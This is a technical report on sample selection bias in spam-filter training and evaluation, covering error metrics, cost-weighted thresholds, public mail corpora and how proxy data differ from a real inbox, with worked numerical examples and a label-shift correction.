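# Sample selection bias and proxy training data in classifier learning

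## How a spam filter learns and what its test score measures

Sample selection bias is the distortion that arises when some members of a population are more likely than others to enter the data that represent it. In machine learning it affects classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort inputs into categories from examples that people have already labeled. The people who build a classifier often cannot collect or label the cases it will meet in use, so they train it on similar-looking data, called proxy data, and usually test it on more of the same. The classifier can therefore do well on the test and still misclassify real cases.

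Spam filtering is a familiar example of the problem. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the field, defines spam as unwanted communication meant to reach an indiscriminate target despite measures to prevent its delivery. Legitimate mail is colloquially called ham. Spam is easy to collect, but people seldom publish their ham because it is private. Early defences relied largely on hand-written rules and shared blocklists of known senders. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), filtering later moved to classifiers trained on mail pooled from many customers, and email became concentrated at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo from the early 2010s.

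### Messages, labels and loss

Let x be a message, represented as a list of numbers, and let y be its label, spam or ham. In the common "bag of words" scheme, each position in the list corresponds to one word and holds a 1 if the message contains that word and a 0 if it does not. A filter is a function h that takes x and returns a label.

The mail follows a probability distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair of message x and label y. This distribution determines how much of the mail is spam, which words are more common in each class, and how reliably a message's text determines its label. The text doesn't fully determine the label, because people disagree about what counts as spam and the same person can be inconsistent. Cormack cites a researcher who carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and labelled three of them differently the second time.

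Nobody knows p. Developers have only a finite sample of labelled messages, which they divide into a training set, for building h, and a test set, for judging it. To judge it they need a loss function ℓ(y′, y), the price of predicting y′ when the truth is y. The simplest loss is 1 for any mistake and 0 otherwise, but the two kinds of mistake need not cost the same. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm: a false alarm costs the 2,000 kroner of a fire brigade's visit, a missed fire the 3,000,000 kroner of the house. The quantity that matters to the user is the expected loss

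L(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

the average loss over all the mail that p could produce. A developer can compute only the average over the messages in hand.

### From words to a decision

Naive Bayes, the method of many early filters, counts how many spam and ham messages contain each word. In an example of Cormack's, the word "money" occurs in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 ham messages. The odds that a message containing it is spam are therefore 100 to 5, or 20 to 1, a probability of 0.952. When the two classes are equally large, the filter multiplies the odds for each word, so a second word with odds of 3 to 1 would bring the total to 60 to 1. Multiplying is correct only if words occur independently of one another within each class. Because they do not ("sildenafil" tends to appear with "Viagra" in both spam and ham), the filter counts some evidence twice. Cormack judges the resulting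 decisions adequate even where the probabilities are far off. The odds also depend on the make-up of the training set. If it had 10,000 ham messages, with "money" just as common among them, the odds for that word would fall from 20 to 1 to 2 to 1.

Logistic regression also sums the weights of the words present, but it fits all the weights together. It converts the sum, z, into a probability of spam, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In a simple training procedure that Cormack describes, all weights start at zero. The program then goes through the labelled messages repeatedly, shifting the weights of the words in each message in proportion to the gap between the label (1 for spam, 0 for ham) and the probability it has just computed. Two words that always appear together share the weight that naive Bayes would give to each in full.

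A support vector machine treats messages as points in a space with one dimension per word and divides that space with a flat boundary, with spam on one side and ham on the other. If many boundaries would separate the two, it chooses the one with the widest margin to the nearest training messages. These nearest messages, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary. Real mail rarely separates cleanly, so the method balances a wider margin against misclassified training messages, using a weight the developer sets.

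All of these methods give each message a score. The filter blocks the message if its score exceeds a threshold t and delivers it otherwise. Raising t lets through more ham but also more spam.

Researchers still use the classical methods as baselines. *A Comparison of Traditional Machine Learning Algorithms and LSTM-Based Deep Learning Models* (2026) compares all three with a neural network on email. Neural models can perform much better. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text messages, a classifier based on the language model BERT missed 1.06 percent of spam and blocked 0.30 percent of ham, while a support vector machine missed 9.53 percent of spam. A test score means the same thing for both kinds of model.

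### Counting the errors

In this report, spam is the positive class and ham (legitimate mail) is the negative class, so a positive result indicates spam. Cormack uses the same convention, as does Fawcett in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. Some papers reverse the classes, so their tables count a blocked legitimate message as a false negative.

Cormack works through a small example in which a filter looks only at the "To:" line of 18 messages from a public collection. The counts were as follows.

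| | Ham | Spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter delivers | 6 (true negatives) | 2 (false negatives) | 8 |
| Filter blocks | 2 (false positives) | 8 (true positives) | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The false positive rate is the share of ham that the filter blocks, here 2/8 = 0.25. The false negative rate is the share of spam that it delivers, 2/10 = 0.20. Recall is the share of spam that it catches, 8/10 = 0.80, which always equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of blocked mail that is spam, also 8/10 in this example. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), again 0.80. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter gets right, 14/18 or 0.78.

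Precision depends on how much of the mail is spam, while the two error rates do not, because each describes only one class. Fawcett notes that the share of spam in research datasets ran from 16.6 to 88.2 percent. The same filter, with the error rates in the table, would have a precision of about 0.39 at the low end of that range and 0.96 at the high end. Accuracy has a similar weakness, since a program that blocks everything has an accuracy of 0.95 where 95 percent of mail is spam.

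Cormack points out that precision and recall also do not determine the false positive rate, because neither uses the number of ham messages correctly delivered. For example, the best system in *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026), a comparison of phishing detectors, had a recall of 97.97 percent, a precision of 71.43 percent and an F1 of 82.62 percent. Combining precision and recall with the system's accuracy, 79.67 percent, shows that the system, Jev, flagged about 38 percent of the legitimate test mail as phishing, which is its false positive rate. The paper recommends using such output for triage and advises against automatic blocking without safeguards.

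The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold t varies across its full range. The area under this curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds and equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen ham message. The 18-message example has 80 possible pairs of one spam and one ham message, and the filter ranked 68 of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.85. Cormack puts typical values for real spam filters at 0.999 or more. The AUC is useful for comparing filters, but it does not determine the error rates at the particular threshold in use.

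### The price of a blocked message

A spam message that gets through irritates its recipient for a moment, but a ham message that the filter deletes may be a job offer, and neither sender nor recipient may ever learn that it was lost. Fawcett quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who considered missed spam a matter of performance and blocked ham "more like bugs". Fawcett also cites Ken Schneider, chief technology officer of the filtering company BrightMail, who held that blocking even a little ham defeats the purpose of a filter, because users must then go back to reading their spam folders.

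In 2000 Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, showed how to turn this asymmetry into a threshold. Suppose that blocking a ham message costs λ times as much as delivering a spam message, and that the filter gives a message the probability q of being spam. Blocking it then costs λ(1 − q) on average, and delivering it costs q. Blocking is the cheaper choice only if

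q > λ/(1 + λ).

If blocking a legitimate message is as bad as letting spam through, the threshold is 0.5. The proposed values were λ = 9, which gives a threshold of 0.9, for a system that returns blocked mail and asks the sender to resend it to a private address, and λ = 999, which gives 0.999, for one that deletes blocked mail.

Fawcett's survey of early practice shows little agreement on the right figure. Sahami and colleagues, who built one of the first naive Bayes filters, used the threshold of 0.999. Graham counted every word in his legitimate mail twice, which is roughly equivalent to a cost ratio of 2. The organisers of the 2003 Data Mining Cup capped the false positive rate at 1 percent without giving a reason. Fawcett lists ratios of 1, 10 and 100 for Androutsopoulos and colleagues, but their 2000 evaluation used 1, 9 and 999. Fawcett calls these methods ad hoc and argues that only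 the end user knows how serious a mistake is.

With unequal costs as the loss, the expected loss per message becomes

λ · P(ham) · (false positive rate) + P(spam) · (false negative rate).

When λ = 999 and half the mail is spam, a false positive rate of one in a thousand is about as bad as delivering all the spam. Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested their filter on 2,412 ham and 481 spam messages. Blocking a single ham message counted as 999 errors, more than the 481 errors from delivering all the spam with no filter. One version of their filter reached a weighted accuracy of 99.912 percent, lower than the 99.980 percent for using no filter. They concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough to use where blocked mail is deleted.

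Missing a bad message can sometimes be the worse error. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) holds that a missed scam does substantially more harm than a legitimate message flagged for review. This is compatible with Fawcett's position, since a scam can empty an account, while a flagged message can still be read. Cormack likewise names viruses and phishing as possible exceptions to the rule that missed spam matters less. For ordinary mail, though, the false positive rate is the more important figure, and small differences in it matter a great deal.

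### Why a held-out score estimates future error

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, writes that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", the division of data into a training set and a test set. This is necessary because a filter's accuracy on its training messages does not show how well it will classify new ones. A program that gives each message the label of the most similar training message makes no mistakes on the training set, because each training message is most similar to itself.

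The held-out messages give an honest estimate under one assumption: the training messages, the test messages and the messages the filter will meet in future are all independent draws from the same distribution p(x, y). Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. If h is complete before anyone looks at the m test messages, then

E[ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)] = L(h) for each test message i, because (xᵢ, yᵢ) comes from p;

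E[(1/m) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)] = (1/m) · m · L(h) = L(h).

On average, the test score equals the expected loss on future mail, but individual scores vary around that value. With 1,000 independent test messages and a true error rate of 2 percent, the typical deviation is about 0.4 percentage points. The false positive rate is estimated only from the ham messages, and there may be few of them.

Seldin warns that calling some data a test set does not make the estimate unbiased. A developer who tries twenty filters on the same test messages and keeps the best has used those messages to choose h, and needs fresh ones to measure how well h performs.

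The proof holds for any distribution p, as long as the test messages and the future messages both come from it. If the test messages come from some other distribution, the same two lines show that the score estimates the filter's error on that distribution instead. The calculation does not reveal the mismatch. Drawing the test messages independently does not correct it, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

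No sampling method can guarantee that the assumption holds for email because, as Cormack observes, many of the messages a filter must classify do not exist yet. Researchers usually shuffle a collection of messages and test the filter on one part after another, which assumes that spam does not change over time. Cormack does not consider such experiments worthless, since every experiment relies on some simplification, but he wants researchers to test this one.

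In an early attempt, Sahami and colleagues tested their best filter on 251 messages from a collection. It blocked no ham and missed 1.7 percent of the spam. They then trained the same kind of filter on all the mail one person had received over a period and tested it on that person's mail from the following week. It missed 20 percent of the spam and blocked 1.7 percent of the ham. The published percentages imply that it missed 9 of about 45 spam messages and blocked 3 of about 177 ham messages. Cormack takes the comparison as evidence that the collected messages did not represent the mail to be filtered. The drop in spam detection is too large to attribute to chance. The comparison does not show whether the filter also did worse on ham, because the collection's test set held only about 30 ham messages, and a filter that blocks 1.7 percent of ham would probably block none of them.

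## Mail collections that stand in for a real inbox

The messages that Sahami and colleagues collected came from a different distribution than the mail that one person actually received. The *target distribution* is the distribution of messages and labels in actual use, for example in one user's future mail. The *proxy distribution* is the distribution of the available training and test data that developers use in place of target data. For a filter h, let L_target(h) and L_proxy(h) be the expected losses under the two distributions. A held-out test on proxy data estimates only L_proxy(h).

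Proxy data differ from a proxy label, which is a record that takes the place of the true label. In a common case that Cormack describes, the recipient reports only the filter's mistakes, and the researcher assumes that the filter classified every unreported message correctly. The messages are the ones the user received, so the inputs match the target, but a substantial share of the labels may be wrong. Both differ from a proxy goal, which is a quantity that developers optimise in place of what the user wants. Cormack accepts standard measures of filter quality as long as optimising them does not replace the search for the most suitable filter. A developer who maximises accuracy on correctly labelled mail from the right inbox is still working towards a proxy goal if blocking a legitimate message and letting spam through do not harm the user equally.

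### Why the target data are out of reach

Capturing all the mail that reaches an inbox is technically simple, but publishing it would expose the owner and every correspondent. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) list operational sensitivity and institutional restrictions, along with privacy, as reasons companies don't release their mail. Researchers therefore choose between a somewhat artificial collection that anyone can use and a realistic one on which only its owner can run experiments. Even mail that people have cleared for release can cause problems. SpamAssassin, which develops the open-source filter of the same name, asks users of its public collection not to feed the messages into live mail systems, because the maintainer's correspondents had complained of receiving bounce messages from such tests.

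Real inboxes also lack labels, because most people read or delete their mail without recording which messages were spam. When researchers ask them to sort it, they make mistakes. Cormack cites a study in which Hotmail users misclassified 3 percent of a random selection of their own incoming messages. In another study, volunteers made 357,380 judgements on 92,186 messages and disagreed with the official label about 6.75 percent of the time. The task is harder for outsiders, since often only the recipient knows whether they requested a newsletter. In *Cleaning a Mail Corpus*, the SpamAssassin project asks for mail that its recipient has checked by hand, and rules out mail from third-party accounts.

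A filter partly determines what future mail it will have to classify, because it can stop people and mailing lists from sending legitimate messages. Mailing-list software commonly suspends subscribers when messages to them bounce, and Cormack reports that many senders, himself included, never write again to someone whose filter has asked them to prove that they are human.

### How researchers built the collections

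One way around the privacy problem is to use ham that is already public. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, downloaded 2,412 messages from the archives of Linguist, a moderated mailing list about linguistics, and added 481 spam messages that one of them had received. The result is Ling-Spam, the collection used for the weighted accuracies given earlier. They conceded that the ham was more topic-specific than most users' mail, but said it was more varied than one might expect, with job postings, software announcements and even angry replies. They thought it good enough for preliminary conclusions until something better appeared. Pampapathi, Mirkin and Levene, in *A Suffix Tree Approach To Email Filtering*, later overstated this position by writing that Ling-Spam's creators deny any bias in the source.

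Ling-Spam contains no receipts, family news or one-line replies from colleagues. Its makers also removed attachments, formatting and all header lines except the subject. When Cormack and a colleague ran working filters on the messages in this form, SpamAssassin missed 95.4 percent of the spam and Bogofilter, another popular filter, missed 59.5 percent. Bogofilter became competitive after they reformatted the messages. The quality of a proxy also depends on the target. Androutsopoulos and colleagues suggest that their experiments could also be treated as a study of filters for open, unmoderated mailing lists, and the same 2,412 messages are a much closer match for that purpose.

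Another approach is to disguise private mail. For the collection PU1, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, replaced every word in one person's mail with a number. They used 481 spam messages from a 22-month period and 618 ham messages from a 36-month period. The ham came from 1,182 English messages that the recipient had saved. The researchers kept only the first five from each sender, assuming that by the sixth the user would have added the sender to an address book whose entries bypass the filter. This limit is reasonable, since such a filter would see only mail from less familiar senders. Using only saved mail is harder to defend, because people seldom save delivery notices, and PU1 therefore can't be used to count how many of them a filter would block.

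The largest body of real office mail became public through a federal investigation into the collapse of the energy company Enron. Mendes, Maia and Praça (2025), in *MeAJOR Corpus*, count 517,401 messages, all unlabelled, so researchers have to add labels and usually bring in spam from elsewhere. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* introduced Enron-Spam, which combines the ham of six employees with fresh spam, keeps each class in time order and varies the proportion of spam as it would vary in a user's mail. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which ran a public evaluation of spam filters from 2005 to 2007, started from the stored mail of 150 Enron executives. Its 2005 collection contains 39,399 ham and 52,790 spam messages, according to the University of Waterloo's *About the 2005 TREC Public Spam Corpus*. The organisers altered the spam they added so that it appeared to have reached Enron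 in the same period. Messages that the recipients had deleted are missing, as they are from PU1.

TREC's 2007 collection contains exactly the messages that one server received over three months, 25,220 ham and 50,199 spam. A related contest at the Conference on Email and Anti-Spam (CEAS) produced a 2008 collection of 27,126 ham and 110,579 spam. Taking both classes from one stream avoids differences between ham and spam that arise only because they came from different sources, but the result still represents only the people whose mail was in that stream.

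The SpamAssassin project instead released its messages openly. The 6,047 messages are posts to public forums, mail whose senders knew it might be published, the maintainer's own messages, newsletters from public news sites, and spam. SpamAssassin divides the ham into 3,900 easy messages and 250 "hard" ones, which resemble spam in their formatting, coloured text and sales-like phrases. Pampapathi and colleagues counted 251 hard messages in the 2003 release, about 6 percent of the ham. They needed more for some experiments, so they added easy ones. The revision history records that the maintainer removed a German message in December 2002. That was only one message, but a collection maintained this way will contain little mail in languages other than English.

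Spam alone is much easier to gather. M3AAWG (2016), an industry group that works against messaging abuse, describes spam traps as servers that receive spam and other email abuse. Some traps are new addresses that nobody uses, and others are abandoned ones. Virus Bulletin's *On the relevance of spam feeds* (2010) warns that a narrow supply of spam lowers the detection rate of any filter that relies on it. A trap is also a *single-class source*, meaning it supplies spam but no ham, so the ham has to come from elsewhere. West Coast Labs, a commercial tester, wrote its ham by hand, and in January 2007 it reported a false positive rate of zero for all seven products it tested. Cormack objects that hand-written messages may not be representative and that the sample was too small to reveal errors on ham.

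Language models have made it easy to invent mail for a dataset. Winokur and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2, with human review at each step, to write matched pairs of legitimate and phishing emails for a fictitious company, Nebulon. They kept 77 legitimate and 69 phishing messages on 17 workplace themes. The messages labelled "legitimate" are simply those not written as phishing, since nobody sent any of this mail in the course of work. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, classified 96.5 percent of the messages correctly in cross-validation, while thirty human participants averaged 82.1 percent. Neither figure estimates accuracy on a real company's inbox, and Winokur and colleagues do not offer the set as a replacement for real organisational mail.

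Other researchers merge existing collections. Mendes and colleagues combined the three TREC collections with two archives of phishing and fraud mail, and had 135,894 messages after cleaning. Their best classifier reached an F1 of 98.34 percent on a held-out fifth of the same data. The two archives contain only malicious messages, so all the legitimate mail in this 2025 collection comes from TREC and is no newer than 2007. Messages are labeled either benign or phishing, so TREC's ordinary advertising spam presumably counts as phishing, in which case the labels would be proxies as well as the messages.

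### From a good score to good performance in use

The case for trusting a held-out score rests on four premises: the test data follow the same distribution as the user's mail, there are enough examples of every kind of message, the labels are correct, and the mail does not change between collection and use. A little algebra shows what each premise contributes. Let S be the average loss on the test messages, judged by their recorded labels. Let L_rec(h) be the expected loss on the proxy distribution when those same recorded labels are the standard, and L_then(h) the expected loss on the user's own mail at the time when researchers assembled the collection. Then

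L_target(h) − S = [L_target(h) − L_then(h)] + [L_then(h) − L_proxy(h)] + [L_proxy(h) − L_rec(h)] + [L_rec(h) − S].

The equation always holds, because the intermediate terms cancel. The brackets contain, in order, the effects of change over time, a difference in distribution, wrong labels, and chance in a finite sample. Only the last tends to shrink as the test set grows. Brackets of opposite sign can offset each other, so a score may be right by luck.

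Estimating a filter's overall error rate takes enough messages in total. Developers need enough of *every kind* because the filter must learn each kind from examples, and because they need examples of a particular kind, such as receipts, to test how the filter treats it.

Researchers disagree about how much the difference in distribution matters in practice. In 2005, the TREC organisers ran filters on their public Enron collection and on three private mailboxes, and Cormack reports that the results differed by no more than chance could explain. Bogofilter's area above the ROC curve (one minus the AUC) was 0.048 percent on the public collection and 0.05 percent on one of the mailboxes. The gap was larger for a filter based on data compression, which had 0.019 and 0.08 percent respectively.

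Grendár, Škutová and Špitalský (2012), in *Spam filtering by quantitative profiles*, found a far larger gap. Their private mail came from a Slovak internet provider, was mostly not in English, and included many advertisements and automatic notifications that counted as ham. With the threshold set to block 0.5 percent of ham, Bogofilter missed 0.40 percent of the spam in TREC 2007 and 13.05 percent of the spam in the private mail. They attribute the good scores on public data largely to the number of header lines, which distinguished spam from ham there but not in the private mail. The collections differ in language, year and type of ham, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one of these. This result is compatible with the earlier agreement between a public collection and three mailboxes, because that agreement is evidence about similar mailboxes and the Slovak mail may not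 be similar.

The 2006 ECML/PKDD Discovery Challenge made the difference in distribution part of the task. Entrants trained filters on labelled mail from some sources and then classified unlabelled mail from others. For the larger training set, the best result Cormack lists is an area above the curve of 3.28 percent, while good filters at TREC stayed below 0.1 percent. The change of source explains only part of this gap, because the organisers had also reduced each message to word counts and dropped rare words. Bickel and Scheffer studied the same problem with nine mail accounts.

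Collectors can also break the same-distribution premise by discarding awkward messages. Cormack reviews a test of 41 commercial filters on real traffic in which the tester removed 600 of about 11,000 messages, including those that the judges could not classify. The removed messages made up 5.5 percent of the mail, far more than the best product's error rates of 0.12 percent on ham and 1 percent on spam. If they were harder than average, as Cormack thinks likely, the published error rates are too low. SpamAssassin's *Corpus Policy* (2004) requires contributors to leave out anti-spam mailing lists, which are "technically ham" but look like spam and would skew the results. The corpus therefore lacks some of the ham that subscribers to those lists receive. Selection by an existing filter has a similar effect on spam. Pampapathi and colleagues tested on 600 spam messages that had all slipped past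 their department's SpamAssassin filter.

The same policy calls for a representative mix of ham, including commercial messages, business discussions and newsletters, and describes this as "a very important point". Public collections seldom have such a mix. NEST-Phish, for instance, has only one legitimate voicemail alert and two legitimate corporate announcements.

Wrong labels matter more as filters improve. If 0.5 percent of the messages labelled ham in a test set are really spam, a perfect filter will block them and have a measured false positive rate of 0.5 percent. That is more than twice the roughly 0.2 percent that Cormack gives for a good learning filter in the laboratory. TREC's organisers reduced such errors by running filters on the labelled mail, re-examining every message where a filter's result differed from the label, and repeating this with other filters. The procedure cannot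 find a message that the judge and all the filters misclassified. The SpamAssassin collection had one ham message among its spam until March 2005.

Mail also changes over time, and SpamAssassin advises against using spam older than six months or ham older than eighteen. In one of TREC's private mailboxes, the share of spam rose from 82 percent to 95 percent between 2004 and 2007. A filter that consults outside sources can also judge the same message differently at a later date. SpamAssassin noted in 2006 that 41 of its ham messages linked to a site that had since appeared on a blocklist, perhaps because the domain had changed hands. The order of testing also affects results. Cormack and a colleague got substantially different results on the TREC 2005 mail depending on whether they shuffled it or trained on the first 90 percent and tested on the last 10.

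The table lists the premise that each collection most clearly violates when it stands in for an ordinary personal inbox. If the inbox is from 2026, every collection above the last row also violates the premise of no change.

| Collection | Source of ham | Source of spam or phishing | Premise most clearly broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | One linguistics mailing list | One recipient | Same distribution |
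| PU1 | One person's saved English mail | The same person | Enough of every kind |
| Enron-Spam, TREC 2005 | Stored office mail | Largely added from elsewhere | Same distribution |
| SpamAssassin | Public posts, donated mail, newsletters | Addresses that are not traps | Enough of every kind |
| TREC 2007, CEAS 2008 | Captured mail streams | The same streams | No change over time |
| Older spam-trap archives | None | Trap addresses | Same distribution |
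| MeAJOR | TREC, 2005 to 2007 | TREC, phishing and fraud archives | Correct labels |
| NEST-Phish | Written with ChatGPT 5.2 | Written with ChatGPT 5.2 | Same distribution |

### An invented mailbox

With real collections, several assumptions usually fail at once, and nobody knows the true error rates on the target inbox. An invented mailbox with fixed numbers makes it possible to calculate the effect of one failure at a time. Its owner receives three kinds of ham: ordinary mail (A), newsletters and receipts (B), and mail in a second language (C). The developer has only a proxy collection, in which B is uncommon and C is almost absent.

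| Kind of ham | Share of ham in the target | Share of ham in the proxy | Share the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary mail | 80% | 94.9% | 0.1% |
| B: newsletters and receipts | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| C: second language | 5% | 0.1% | 60% |

In both target and proxy, 2 percent of the spam is in the second language. The developer trains the filter on 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages from the proxy. On average the ham then consists of 4,745 messages of kind A, 250 of kind B and 5 of kind C, while 100 of the spam messages are in the second language. Within each kind, messages are alike in target and proxy, so the finished filter blocks the same share of them in both. Its false positive rate is the average of the three blocking rates, weighted by how common each kind is:

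proxy: 0.949 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.60 = 0.0025, or about 0.25 percent;

target: 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.0338, or about 3.4 percent.

A developer who tests the filter on held-out proxy mail would expect it to block two or three of every 1,000 legitimate messages. In the owner's inbox it blocks about 34 per 1,000, 30 of them in the second language. The labels in this example are correct and the mail does not change, so the whole gap comes from the different mix of legitimate mail in the proxy and the inbox.

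## Four ways an example can be selected, and the shifts they cause

In the invented mailbox, ham in the second language rarely reached the developer's collection, but spam in that language reached it as often as other spam. Economists studied this kind of uneven collection in surveys. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Hein gives the example of predicting income from a questionnaire. Richer people are usually less likely to answer, so a model fitted to the answers predicts incomes that are too low, and sending out more questionnaires does not help. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a correction that estimates each person's probability of entering the sample and uses it to adjust the model.

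Heckman's procedure applied only to linear regression, which predicts a number. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, restated the problem for classifiers. She attached a *selection variable* s to every example from the target distribution, with s = 1 if the example gets into the sample and s = 0 if it does not. The developer sees only the examples with s = 1, so the proxy distribution is p(x, y | s = 1). Bayes' rule connects it to the target:

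p(x, y | s = 1) = p(x, y) · P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1).

Writing this once for spam and once for ham with the same content x, and dividing, gives

odds of spam given x in the proxy = odds of spam given x in the target × r(x),

where r(x) = P(s = 1 | x, spam) / P(s = 1 | x, ham). The ratio r(x) is the number of times likelier a spam message with content x is to enter the sample than a ham message with the same content. If it equals 1, selection has not changed the label probabilities for that content.

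### The four cases

Selection is random when s depends on neither the input nor the label, as when a mail server copies one message in ten at random. The sample then has the same distribution as the full stream. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (Chang, Yih and McCann, 2008) describes a system that came close to this, Microsoft's Hotmail Feedback Loop. It picked messages at random from the incoming mail of more than 200,000 volunteers, including messages headed for the junk folder or deletion, and asked the recipients to label them. The sample was not quite random. Each volunteer received at most one request a day, so a message to someone who got little mail was more likely to be selected than a message to someone who got a lot. The sample also excluded mail that Hotmail deleted on arrival, such as mail from known spammers.

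In the next case, s depends on the input but not on the label once the input is known. Suppose a collector saves space by discarding nine out of ten messages with attachments, spam and ham alike. Messages with attachments become rarer, but r(x) = 1, so the fraction of them that is spam is the same as in the inbox. If the collector discards all of them, the sample contains no information about them. The *coverage* condition rules this out by requiring that every kind of input that occurs in the target have some chance of occurring in the proxy.

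Zadrozny considers selection that depends only on the input x the most important case for classifiers in practice. This condition requires x to include every variable that affects selection. For example, the inputs to a model that predicts a treatment's side effects must include the patient details that doctors use to decide whom to treat, even if those details have no direct bearing on side effects. She accepts that the condition may fail, but argues that it is still more realistic than the usual assumption of random selection.

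Selection can also depend on the label alone. Suppose 90 percent of the mail in an inbox is spam, and a developer keeps all the ham but only one in nine spam messages, chosen at random. The training set is then half spam, and r(x) = 1/9 for every message. Storkey, in another chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, notes that practitioners often balance classes this way on purpose, because collecting enough of the rare class would otherwise require an unmanageable amount of data.

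The invented mailbox is an example of selection on both input and label. Suppose half of its owner's mail is spam. A collector would produce the developer's proxy by keeping all the ordinary ham, 28 percent of the newsletters and receipts, 1.7 percent of the second-language ham, and 84 percent of the spam in either language. For second-language mail, r(x) is then about 50. The probability that a second-language message is spam is 29 percent in the inbox (odds of 2 to 5) and 95 percent in the proxy (odds of 20 to 1). Zadrozny concludes that when selection depends on both input and label, developers cannot hope to learn the relation between them from the selected sample unless they also have the variables that control selection, for unselected as well as selected examples.

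Which case applies depends on what x contains. The mailbox calculation assumed that x contains only a message's language. If x contained the full text, and the text always determined whether a message was spam, the label y would be a function of x, and selection on both x and y would amount to selection on x alone. P(y|x) would then be the same in proxy and target, but the filter would still have only five examples of second-language ham to learn from.

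### Which shift each kind of selection causes

Zadrozny matches three of these cases to existing terms from the statistics of missing data. Data are missing "completely at random" when selection is random, "at random" when it depends only on the input, and "not at random" when it depends on both the input and the label. Discarding nearly all messages with attachments counts as "at random", despite the everyday meaning of the phrase, because whether a message is missing depends only on something the developer can see. *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (Mai, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines "not at random" as any dependence of s on the label once the input is known, which would include selection on the label alone.

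Each case leads to a different kind of shift between target and proxy. In *covariate shift*, the input frequencies P(x) differ while P(y|x) stays the same. In *label shift*, the class proportions P(y) differ while the make-up of each class, P(x|y), stays the same. In *concept shift*, P(y|x) differs, so the same message has different label probabilities in proxy and target.

| Selection depends on | Missing-data term | r(x) | Resulting shift |
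|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Completely at random | 1 | None |
| Input only | At random | 1 | Covariate shift |
| Label only | None in Zadrozny's list | The same for every message | Label shift |
| Input and label | Not at random | Varies between messages | Concept shift |

Label shift also changes P(y|x), so it overlaps with concept shift, but it is much easier to correct because it multiplies the odds for every message by the same factor. Tasche (2022) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that selection produces covariate shift if and only if s and y are independent given x, which is the case of selection on the input.

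Authors disagree about which of these cases to call sample selection bias. Zadrozny lists all four but reserves the term for selection on the input. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses "selection bias" for changes in P(x). Storkey uses the term only when selection depends on the label, and otherwise calls the result covariate shift. Here the term is used broadly, for selection that depends on the input, the label or both. Two papers that seem to disagree about whether selection bias harms a classifier may be discussing different cases.

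Selection can change P(y|x) without changing the best decision. Hein shows that, when both errors are equally bad, the best decision changes only where selection moves P(y|x) across one half. A message with odds of 1,000 to 1 in the target and r(x) = 1/9 still has odds of 111 to 1 in the proxy, so blocking it is the best decision in both. With λ = 999, however, blocking requires odds above 999 to 1, so the same change would reverse the decision.

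Selection cannot produce every shift, because a collector can leave messages out but cannot add any. Hein shows that the proxy can be a selection from the target only if the ratio p_proxy(x, y)/p_target(x, y) has an upper limit. For ham in the invented mailbox, the ratio is largest for ordinary mail, at 0.949/0.80 = 1.19, so the collector could have kept at most 1/1.19, or 84 percent, of the ham. If the ratio has no upper limit, the share that the collector could have kept falls to zero. This can happen even when both distributions cover all possible values. For example, if two bell curves have the same width but different centres, the ratio of one to the other grows without limit towards one tail.

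Mail from one year often cannot be treated as a selection from another year's mail. Fawcett describes a flood of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon faded, and few of its distinctive words kept much predictive value. Training mail from that month is not a selection from later mail, because later inboxes lack these advertisements. Mail from 2002 also lacks them, so no selection from it could match the mail of April 2003. Similarly, "nigeria" and "assistance" were not strong signs of spam before the scam that asked for help moving money out of a Nigerian bank account.

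According to Hein, a developer can safely discard training examples of a kind that the target lacks. The opposite defect is more serious, because without further assumptions nobody can make useful predictions about a kind that the training data lack.

### Correcting for a different share of spam

Label shift has a simple correction. Let π be the share of spam in training and π′ the share in use. By Bayes' rule,

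odds in training = [P(x | spam)/P(x | ham)] · π/(1 − π),

odds in use = [P(x | spam)/P(x | ham)] · π′/(1 − π′).

The first factor is the same in both lines, because the make-up of each class has not changed. Dividing one line by the other removes it:

odds in use = odds in training × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

Tasche credits the formula to Saerens and colleagues and to Elkan. For a filter trained at 50 percent spam and used at 90 percent, the formula multiplies the odds of spam by (0.9/0.1)/(0.5/0.5) = 9. An output of 0.5 becomes odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. An output of 0.1 becomes 0.5, and an output of 0.9 becomes 0.988.

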